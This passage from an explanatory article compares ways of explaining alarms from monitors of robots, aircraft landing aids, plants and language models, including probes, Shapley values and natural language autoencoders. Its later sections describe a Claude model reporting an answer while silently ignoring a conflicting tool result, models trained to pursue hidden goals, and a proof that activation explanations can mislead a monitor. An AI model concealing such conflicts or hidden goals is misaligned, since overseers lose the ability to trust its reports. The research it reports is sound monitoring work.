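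This probe also predicts the likely type of failure, such as a missed grasp, from a list of ten. On new simulated tasks, it was up to 79% more accurate than always choosing the most common type, but on new tasks with the real robot, it was only 8% more accurate. The accuracy measure gives each type equal weight, so if all ten types occurred in the simulated test, always choosing the most common would score 10%, and the probe would score at most 18%.

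### Information the model may not use

A probe is fitted to any pattern in the activations that correlates with its label, whether or not the model uses that pattern, so the label may not be the reason for the model's behaviour.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such a test on a vision model that counts objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for individual image patches, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's answer, so a probe can be accurate where the activations no longer affect the output. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the objects did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there.

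Language models can also contain information that a probe can read but that has little effect on their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the broader category a word belongs to can be read from a model's activations. In Qwen3 14B, a probe could often read the category, but the directions it used only weakly influenced the words the model predicted. In 2021, Elazar and others removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that how well a probe performs need not match how much the model needs the information.

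A probe may also detect something other than what its label says. The window probe for Gemini raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but on 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so its score probably reflects a prompt's subject as well as the intent behind it. Similarly, the progress probe may detect the policy's own record of its progress, or only how full the bowl looks in the camera image. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that progress can be read from the activations, but they didn't test whether the policy's movements depend on that information.

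This doesn't make the alarms less useful, because a monitor needs only a pattern that reliably accompanies failure, but it does limit what their labels can explain. "Likely missed grasp" means that the activations resemble those that came before missed grasps in the training runs. A robot's supervisor who sees this label knows to watch the gripper, but not whether the policy misjudged the distance, misread the instruction or lost sight of the object.

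## How is an alarm turned into an explanation?

Inside a monitor, an alarm is usually just a number that has passed a threshold. To compare the ways of explaining that number, suppose a landing monitor gives a foggy runway image an alarm score of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rejects any image above 0.5. The image's edge measurement is 12, while training images range from 30 to 85, and the image is also brighter than normal. (These figures are invented.)

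Some explanations come directly from the calculation that raised the alarm. Others need a second calculation, which takes time and may not match the first.

### Templates and rules

The simplest explanation comes from a template, a sentence that designers write in advance and the monitor completes with measured values, such as "Runway image rejected. Edges detected: 12 (normal range 30 to 85)." The numbers always come from measurements, and engineers can check every possible message before release. But templates cover only the situations the designers foresaw, and their wording can still claim more than the evidence supports. "Rejected because of fog" would do so here, because a dirty lens also removes edges.

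EASA sees similar advantages in fixed wording when a crew and an AI system talk to each other. A strict syntax makes clear which parameter a message concerns and what its value is, so the message is less likely to be misinterpreted. However, crews have to remember the fixed phrases. Free natural language is more flexible and lets the crew ask for clarification, but misunderstandings can cause operational errors and add to the workload.

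A rule-based explanation names the expectation that the system violated. Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, built a monitor that judges whether a self-driving car's next action, or a description of a scene, is reasonable:

1. The monitor converts the system's log into simple linked statements, such as "the light is red" and "the next action is to move forward".
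2. A reasoning program compares these statements with a set of rules. The rules for cars come from the Massachusetts driving manual. Those for scenes concern basic kinds of action and draw on a database of common-sense facts.
3. The program records which rules applied and which facts supported them.
4. A second program combines the rule descriptions and the supporting facts into readable text.

An operator might read, "Moving forward is unreasonable because the traffic light is red." As with the factory robot's braking rule, this explanation is faithful to the monitor's decision, but it doesn't explain why the car planned to move.

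The monitor judged all 24 driving cases correctly, but these were just the combinations of four light states, three movements, and a pedestrian or none. Gilpin and Kagal expect lower accuracy with the more complex rules a working vehicle would need. On 100 scene descriptions, accuracy was 82%. They also asked 100 online workers to rate how convincing 40 of the explanations were, and the average was 3.94 out of 5. A wrong judgement can also come with a convincing explanation, so this rating doesn't measure accuracy.

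Simple rules also raise false alarms when a system breaks them for a good reason. *OLED* (2026) describes a robot monitor in which each rule specifies when it applies, what visible evidence counts as a violation, and which exceptions are acceptable. A rule might require a robot to keep hold of a cup it is carrying, except when it has set the cup down to open a door. The operator can then check whether the monitor overlooked an exception.

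### Distance from normal operation

A monitor that learned from data can report which normal pattern a case is closest to and how far away it is, though it has no written rule to explain an alarm. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) does this with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents normal data as a set of overlapping oval clouds, called "regimes". The monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance from a new reading to every regime and reports the nearest one.

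In network connection data, normal records were typically 1.1 standard deviations from the nearest normal regime, and anomalies were typically 10.3 away. An operator could therefore see the message "This record is 10 standard deviations from the nearest normal regime, number 2."

For a batch of recent readings, Asadi calculates the "unexplained mass":

U = readings farther than τ from every regime / all readings in the batch.

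When anomalies made up 10% of a batch of network records, U rose from 0.1% to 10.1%. The operator would be told that about 10% of the batch matches no known operating regime. The estimate was rougher on breast scan data, where U was already 4% in clean batches and rose to 9%.

The right limit τ depends on how many measurements each reading contains. With d measurements, a normal reading lies about √d standard deviations from the centre of its regime, because small deviations add up. With 64 measurements that is 8, so the usual limit of 3 makes every normal reading count as unexplained. Asadi instead sets τ to the distance that 99% of normal readings should stay within, which is about 4.1 for six measurements and 9.7 for 64. On a dataset with 64 measurements, this raised the AUROC for spotting contaminated batches from 0.50 to 0.89. The message to the operator should also include the limit,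 because "10 standard deviations away" is extreme with three measurements but barely over the limit with 64.

This statistic can't detect a change in how often the known regimes occur. If a pump starts running at full load all day instead of for an hour, every reading still matches a known regime and U stays low. On three datasets with such changes, its AUROC was 0.47, 0.17 and 0.01. A test that compares whole batches detected the changes almost perfectly, but its alarms came with no explanation.

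The regimes are also only clusters that a statistical procedure found, so they may not correspond to physical modes such as "full load". An operator learns little from the label "regime 2" until an engineer works out what that regime is.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution divides the alarm score among the inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payout among players according to what each contributed.

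In the runway example, let A be the lack of edges and B the excess brightness. To score the image "without" a feature, the monitor replaces that feature with a normal value. Suppose this gives:

| Unusual features present | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If A is added first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, a contribution of 0.3. If B is already present, A raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.6. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.45. B contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with neither (0.1) and the score with both (0.9).

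The pilot would see two bars, or a line such as "Few edges +0.45, brightness +0.35". If the features are image regions, the result is a heat map over the picture. The bars don't show how much of the total comes from the two features occurring together. On their own, few edges adds only 0.3 and brightness 0.2. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the method gives half of it to each.

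For N inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v is the alarm score. Two inputs need four scores, but 20 need more than a million. Practical tools therefore approximate. SHAP, the most common one, fits a simple weighted model to the scores. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) adapts SHAP to the signals of a nuclear reactor, to help judge whether an anomaly comes from falsified data or from another cause, such as a broken sensor.

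Even exact Shapley values can attribute part of an anomaly to a healthy sensor. Suppose two sensors normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The first reads exactly its average, while a fault has pushed the second five standard deviations too high. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) scores readings by how improbable they are. Leaving out constants, its formula gives 0 for the first reading alone, 12.5 for the second alone and 34.7 for the pair. The healthy sensor's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 22.2 (34.7 − 12.5), or 11.1. That is about a third of the pair's score, because the healthy sensor's average reading is improbable given the faulty one.

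In simulations with the same correlation, the probability that a test based on Shapley values wrongly flagged the healthy sensor approached 1 as the fault in the other sensor grew. A test that scored only the healthy sensor's reading didn't get worse, because the faulty sensor can't affect that score.

Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, proved that the extra computation is unnecessary when sensors are independent. Each reading adds the same amount to the score regardless of which others are present, so the average over all combinations equals the score for that reading alone. For two strongly correlated sensors with a constant error added to one, the Shapley test was better when the correlation was positive and worse when it was negative. These proofs assume an ideal detector that knows the exact distributions of healthy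 and faulty data, which no real monitor does.

### What would have prevented the alarm

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have prevented the alarm, such as: "The monitor would have accepted this image if its edge measurement had been 34 instead of 12." *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) finds such changes by minimising

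penalty if x′ still looks abnormal + λ × distance between x and x′,

where x is the real input, x′ is the altered one and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Starting from x, a program adjusts the values step by step to reduce this total. A separate step first selects the features that matter, which keeps the explanation short.

One alarm can have several correct counterfactuals. In the runway example, restoring normal brightness lowers the score to 0.4, and restoring normal edges lowers it to 0.3. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.5, so "the image was too bright" and "the image had too few edges" are both valid explanations. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) calls this the Rashomon effect and notes that it is unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, to show the user. For example, a pilot who sees only the brightness explanation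 might blame glare.

A counterfactual is faithful to the detector's decision if the altered input no longer triggers the alarm, but that doesn't mean the alteration would fix the underlying problem. For example, darkening the image in software would stop this alarm without making the runway any easier to see.

*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) suggests giving different readers different explanations. In its example, a system looks for anomalies in drone images. The operator receives a verdict, a comparison of expected and observed behaviour, and a confidence level, while people who want to know how the model reached its decision receive highlighted regions and counterfactuals.

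### Similar past cases

A monitor can also show the operator earlier cases that resemble the current one. For the foggy image, these might be pictures from five earlier approaches, with labels such as "fog" and "wet lens".

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses similar training examples to explain predictions about malicious circuits hidden in chip designs. For each logic gate, the system finds the five most similar examples and shows their labels and the exact lines of the designs they came from. The neighbours' labels agreed with the system's prediction 96.5% of the time on average. But the system bases its prediction on those same labels, so the agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. If a majority of the five decides the prediction, agreement can't fall below 60%.

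If a different kind of detector raised the alarm, similar cases only illustrate it, because the detector never used them. A new type of failure may also have no close precedent, but the search will still return the five nearest cases unless designers set a maximum distance.

*Diviner* (2026), a system for diagnosing incidents in large computing infrastructure, treats past cases more cautiously. It retrieves incidents with similar symptoms and lists what they have in common with the current one, such as the same service or type of failure. Each match remains a hypothesis until checks on the live system confirm it.

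### Text written by a language model

Language models can turn any of this material into ordinary sentences. In some systems, the same model also decides whether something is wrong.

*ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses several models to check smart-home video. Each model describes the scene, judges whether it is abnormal, and then reconsiders using extra information, such as a list of typical anomalies. The system measures how much the models disagree on the description and the judgement, and how often they revise their answers. It can pass the most uncertain cases to a human expert, who could also use these measurements to see whether the models disagreed about what the video shows or about whether it is abnormal.

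*SCOPE* (2026) monitors readbacks in air traffic control, in which pilots repeat the controller's instructions. A single language model both detects errors and writes an explanation that compares the intent and details of the instruction and the readback. For example, it might write that the pilot read back an altitude of 6,000 feet instead of 5,000. The system also proposes a correction in standard phraseology.

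*SCOPE* relies on the shared model to keep the explanation consistent with the decision, but sharing a model doesn't guarantee consistency. In an example from *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a system that produces both an anomaly score and a text reported a sudden car accident in the text, while the score stayed below 0.2 throughout the video.

The alternative is to have conventional software find the evidence and use the language model only to understand questions and explain results. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, recommend this based on their work at two gas power plants, where naming the wrong cause can misdirect the response to an incident. When they replaced an AI agent with fixed execution plans on 40 test questions, the plans used a twentieth of the tokens, took a third of the time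 and retrieved the same evidence on every run.

### Detectors decide and a language model writes

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, built detectors that assign an unusual sensor reading to one of three causes: a change in the process, a failing instrument, or corruption of the value on its way to the software. A wrong diagnosis can lead a technician to service a working sensor.

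The detectors use a fixed list of 14 rules to assign a cause to an alarm. For example, the pump in one simulated tank can change the water level by at most 0.075 cm per second. If the reading jumps by more than about 1.6 cm in five seconds, a threshold that allows for noise, the rules attribute the jump to the instrument. If the evidence is inconclusive, the detectors return "undetermined".

Some causes look the same from a single sensor, and better wording of the explanation can't supply the missing information. For example, a slow rise in the reading could come from rising water or from a drifting instrument. With one sensor, the detectors correctly attributed only 2 of 207 drifts to the instrument. With a second sensor that measured how fast the level was really changing, they correctly attributed 198 of 213.

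A month later, Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, added a language model that runs on a local computer. It receives the detectors' decision and evidence, writes a short explanation and picks a next step from a list of permitted checks. The operator sees the result only if it passes six mechanical rules:

1. The reply has the required format.
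2. It names the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in the explanation appears in the evidence, allowing for rounding. If the evidence contains 7.43, the text may use 7.4 but not 7.5.
4. The recommended check belongs to that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause, according to a list of phrases.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

If the model fails to respond or its reply breaks any rule, the operator gets a template with the cause, its meaning, two lines of evidence, the times and a recommended check.

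Klymenko tested four models on 260 incidents from simulated tanks and heated vessels, and ran one model a second time through different software. The models wrote 1,300 explanations, of which 1,296 passed. The other four each lacked a closing bracket. Klymenko also asked the models to work out the cause themselves, once from the detectors' evidence and once from the raw readings.

| Model (parameters) | Accepted texts that quote a measurement | Median time to write | Correct cause from the evidence | Correct cause from raw readings |
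|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 14% | 0.23 s | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15% | 0.47 s | 59% | 38% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 45% | 0.61 s | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 65% | 14.7 s | 52% | 41% |

The detectors chose the right cause in 234 of the 260 incidents, or 90%. The models did especially badly on corrupted data, which they often mistook for a failing instrument but the detectors always recognised. This supports having the detectors, rather than these models, decide the cause. But all four models were small, older open ones, and Klymenko didn't test larger hosted models. The simulated faults were also the kinds that the detectors' rules were written to recognise.

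In the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, every accepted text stated the wrong decision, because the second rule would have rejected a reply that named the true cause. At least four of these decisions were "undetermined", which leaves the operator without a cause. The others named a false cause, which the text may have supported with real measurements and a recommended check. Most of the incidents given a false cause were probably instrument drifts, so an operator would have read that the process had changed when the sensor was at fault.

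Letting the models overrule the detectors would have led to more errors. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the true cause in 9 of the 26 incidents the detectors got wrong, but it also disagreed with them in 89 of the 234 they got right. The other three models found the true cause in only one of the 26.

Klymenko rated a random sample of 50 accepted texts and judged 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. All four unfaithful texts came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote 20 of the 50. Three of the four described growing noise as a constant error in the reading. Two other texts said a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, which was the time between the first alarm and the decision. They passed the third rule because 40 was in the evidence, and Klymenko leniently rated them faithful. Eight of the ten texts from Llama 3.2 only restated the definition of the cause,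 as in "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", which can be faithful but tells the operator almost nothing. Klymenko was the only rater and had built the system, and no operator judged whether the texts were useful.

The test also left out false alarms, because every incident contained a real fault. When Klymenko added faults to recorded industrial signals, the detectors raised 3.6 false alarms per hour, and the language model would presumably have written a fluent explanation for each.

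### Which explanations arrive in time?

The largest of these models needs about 15 seconds to write an explanation, and an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time. The pilot then needs several more seconds to read the 30-word explanation. The whole approach from 3 nautical miles takes only about three minutes.

| Explanation | Work after the alarm | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
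| Template or violated rule | Fill in a sentence | During an approach, if short |
| Distance to the nearest regime | Almost none, since the monitor already has the distance | During an approach, if the regime has a meaningful name |
| Shapley values | Up to 2ᴺ scores, or an approximation | Later review, unless there are few inputs |
| Counterfactual | A step-by-step search | Later review |
| Similar past cases | One search, then time to study the cases | Radiology, plant diagnosis or later review |
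| Text from a small language model | About 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | Plants and other slow processes |
| Text from a large language model | About 15 seconds | Slow processes or later review |

If each score takes a millisecond, computing exact Shapley values for 20 inputs takes over 17 minutes. That's too slow for a pilot but fine for an engineer investigating the rejected landing the next day. Even a fast explanation may be too much to read during a go-around, so the cockpit could show only "Runway image unreliable" and the rest could be saved for later.

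Klymenko suggests showing the template immediately and replacing it when the language model's text arrives. This would suit a control room better than a cockpit, where a message that changes mid-reading could distract the pilot. Designers also have to limit how long the system waits for the model. In tests with short time limits, the template took at most 10.3 seconds to appear when the model server failed. The main experiment allowed waits of up to five minutes.

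Finding the cause of a fault can take longer than writing the explanation. In Klymenko's simulations, the detectors typically picked up a fault after 3 seconds, then collected another 40 seconds of readings before selecting a cause. If the reading was still changing, they could wait up to four minutes. An operator who has to act before a cause is selected will have the alarm but no explanation.

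## Do the explanations reflect what the system actually did?

An explanation can be timely and clear but still wrong about what happened. Like the earlier message "image too dark", it may be consistent with the evidence and the detector's decision but not accurately describe the model's computation.

### One message, checked three ways

In the foggy runway example, the monitor rejects the image, which has an alarm score of 0.9, and the pilot reads "Runway image rejected: too few edges." After the flight, an engineer runs the landing network on the rejected image and finds that it would have placed the aircraft 200 metres too far left. (These figures are invented too.) The engineer then checks the message against each thing it might describe.

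| What the message might describe | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Measure the edges again | 12, against a normal range of 30 to 85 |
| The detector's decision | Restore normal edges and rerun the monitor | The score falls to 0.3 and the alarm stops |
| The network's computation | Restore normal edges and rerun the network | The position is still 200 metres off |

The message is faithful to the evidence and to the detector's decision, but not to the network's computation, because the fog didn't cause the position error. The network had identified a taxiway as the runway, and it would do the same in clear weather. A pilot who thought the message gave the cause of the error would expect the landing aid to work once the fog lifted. But a clear image would have plenty of edges, so the monitor would accept it and raise no alarm when the network repeated the error.

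Software can check a message against the evidence, as Klymenko's rule about numbers does, and engineers can rerun a detector they own. Explanations of the network's computation are harder to check, because nobody has a record of why the network produced its output to compare them with.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The most direct test is to remove what the explanation names and see whether the output changes. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a mix of a few learned components, and found components that responded strongly to one name. One could explain the prediction "Mary" by pointing to an active Mary component. Removing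 such a component weakened the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. The components that responded most selectively also tended to have less effect on the output.

Deletion can make a part seem less or more important than it was. A model may be able to reach the same answer another way, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that it wasn't using the deleted part. A deletion can also create an input unlike anything in training. If an engineer paints a grey rectangle over the runway, the network may fail because of the rectangle.

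In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and redrew the maps. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a faithful map should have changed a great deal. Some did, including those from plain gradients, which measure how much the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Others, such as those from guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the upper layers were random and still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does without a network.

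A heat map that traces the sides of a runway would convince most pilots, because that is where they would look. Randomising the network's weights and checking whether the map changes shows whether it depends on what the network has learned. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

Researchers can also compare explanation methods with one another, for example by measuring the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. If one method's top three features are edges, brightness and roll, and another's are edges, saturation and distance, their agreement is 1/3. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six popular methods and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered and in what order. The data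 scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods. Even agreement wouldn't have shown that the explanations were right, since methods can share a flaw, just as five networks shared some of the brain-scan detector's mistakes.

The remaining approach is to plant a cause, so that researchers know at least one true cause in advance. They put a misleading hint in a prompt, confirm that the model's answer changes when they remove the hint, and check whether the explanation mentions it. But planted causes are simple and all of one kind. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints and only 2 on more general questions.

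### What attribution can't settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear, can do no better than guessing at some ordinary questions. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline output. It is linear if the contributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the contributions for each. Shapley values and integrated gradients, two widely used methods, have both properties.

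The problem arises even in a monitor that reads only brightness. If the score is 0.1 at normal brightness and 0.9 for the current image, completeness requires brightness to receive +0.8. Two such monitors can still respond differently to a small change. In one, the score rises steadily with brightness, so darkening the image slightly would lower it. In the other, the score peaks at 1.0 just below the current brightness and then falls, so darkening the image slightly would raise it. Both get the same explanation, "brightness +0.8", so an operator can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the exposure.

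Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because somebody could add a curve like this to any of them. Suppose an engineer uses the contributions to decide whether a small increase in some feature would raise the score. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the chance of a correct "no". In the worst case,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and an engineer who flips a coin also gets 1.

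The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a class flexible enough to include curves like the second monitor's. Large neural networks form such a class, but plain weighted sums don't. The theorem also concerns only what happens close to the current input. A designer can still use the contribution of +0.8 to calculate exactly what the score would be at normal brightness. Attribution can therefore be useful, but the designer has to say which question the bars on the screen are meant to answer.

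Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping attribution where possible and instead deciding on a question, changing the input to test it, and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues have since automated this for language models. Their system looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers, and an AI agent then investigates each case by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs before and after.

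In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b. The model had relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic.

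That explanation is about as well supported as explanations of neural networks get, though it describes which input mattered and not the steps inside the network. An investigation costs one or two dollars and needs hundreds of answers, so it suits later review. It also works only where the system can repeat the case, and a robot can't repeat the moment it dropped the cup.

### Turning activations into text

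Some newer methods aim at the computation itself, by training a language model to describe another model's activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one of them at the AI company Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder works like the image autoencoder described earlier, except that the short code in the middle is a piece of text:

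1. Researchers record an activation h of the target model at one token, usually from a middle or late layer.
2. A copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

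The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Anthropic's model Claude had written, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Nothing in the score requires the text to be true, or even readable. It stays readable because of the early practice on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point.

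The texts can still be informative. In one check before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal components affect the output, supported this account.

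In another test, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with the mouse version about half the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the verbalizers made false claims about the input at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. The verbalizers were more reliable about the general theme than about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for recurring themes and checking them by other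 means.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. For example, one source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Some of the unsupported claims may be fair guesses about what comes next in the text. Even so, an operator couldn't rely on any single sentence from these explanations without checking it.

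More training doesn't seem to help. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. But the explanations also became more informative. A reader model given only the explanation picked the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

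Activation oracles take a different approach. An oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model hiding a word?" Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activation gets in. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the software adds the target's activation h to the oracle's own internal state r, after scaling h to the same length:

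new r = r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖.

Developers train the oracle on questions with known answers. It can then answer an operator's own question, but the question can also make the answer wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up answer about memorable brand names.

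Neither tool is a runtime monitor by itself. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. A system could use a probe that needs little compute to raise the alarm, then have a verbalizer describe the few activations that triggered it. The operator would need to know that the description comes from a second model and can't be a record of the probe's decision, because the probe never used it.

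### Identifying an activation without describing it

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, presented the method as one that does "speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld (2026) objected to that wording in October in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a text can contain everything needed to identify an activation without describing what the activation does.

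In their example, a text claims that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first claim alone. If someone deleted the second claim, or replaced it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation. The score doesn't directly reward a true account of the activation's role.

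Šekrst and Geld contrast this with a 2025 test by Lindsey and others, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal component for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a component for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas component had played no part in the answer, the model should still have answered "Austin" after the replacement.

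In the original experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score does seem to favour truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of those claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. They also point out that false claims related to the subject affected the score more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards getting close to the activation.

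The other objection is that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text changed the model's behaviour. The edited words did lead to a different activation, but the reconstruction score alone wouldn't have shown what that activation does. That became clear only from the change in the model's rhyme.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turned a similar point into a proof. Suppose a verbalizer V swaps the words "fog" and "glare" in every text it writes, and the reconstructor R swaps them back before reading. If σ is the swap, then

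(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

so every reconstruction comes out exactly as before, and so does the score. A pilot reading the text would get the wrong cause every time. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a human reader will learn the truth. The proof leaves open whether the two tend to go together in practice.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without describing them plausibly. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an autoencoder on entirely implausible descriptions. It ended up reconstructing activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Denamganaï reports reconstruction scores of 0.68 for this autoencoder and 0.70 for the ordinary one.

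Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the released autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each test offered one true account of a conversation and eight false ones, and was scored from 0% for uninformed guessing to 100% for a perfect ranking. When the false accounts came from other conversations, readers of the Qwen explanations scored between 58% and 74%. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two details changed, an AI judge reading the explanation scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. An activation oracle's answers gave 19%. The explanations were good enough to identify the conversation the model was reading, but not to catch a false detail in an account of it.

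Explanations matter more when they describe the model's processing, since an operator can always look up the conversation. Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions and reran the model without them to find out when a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the autoencoder's explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its influence.

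Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test in November on Qwen3-8B. They showed the model 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked, and had a judge decide from the explanation whether the mark had misled the model. Several changes to the autoencoder improved most of their other results but not the result of this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results make that less likely, at least for the models Denamganaï studied, and suggest that the verbalizer loses the information.

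Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result with behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had it estimate whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Access to an autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve the predictions, whichever predictor they used. The autoencoder's texts usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

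Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but these results suggest a slightly different practical problem from the one in their example. They worry about fluent but false accounts of what an activation does, whereas the texts in these tests mostly gave no such account, and readers had to supply the cause themselves.

The texts can still be useful as leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. Agents with an autoencoder could find the root cause without the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language more accurately from the autoencoder's texts than from the essay itself. But leads need a second test, and Šekrst and Geld point out that this test is missing where it matters most, because nobody can look up whether a deployed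 model is hiding a goal.

### Do the proposed remedies help?

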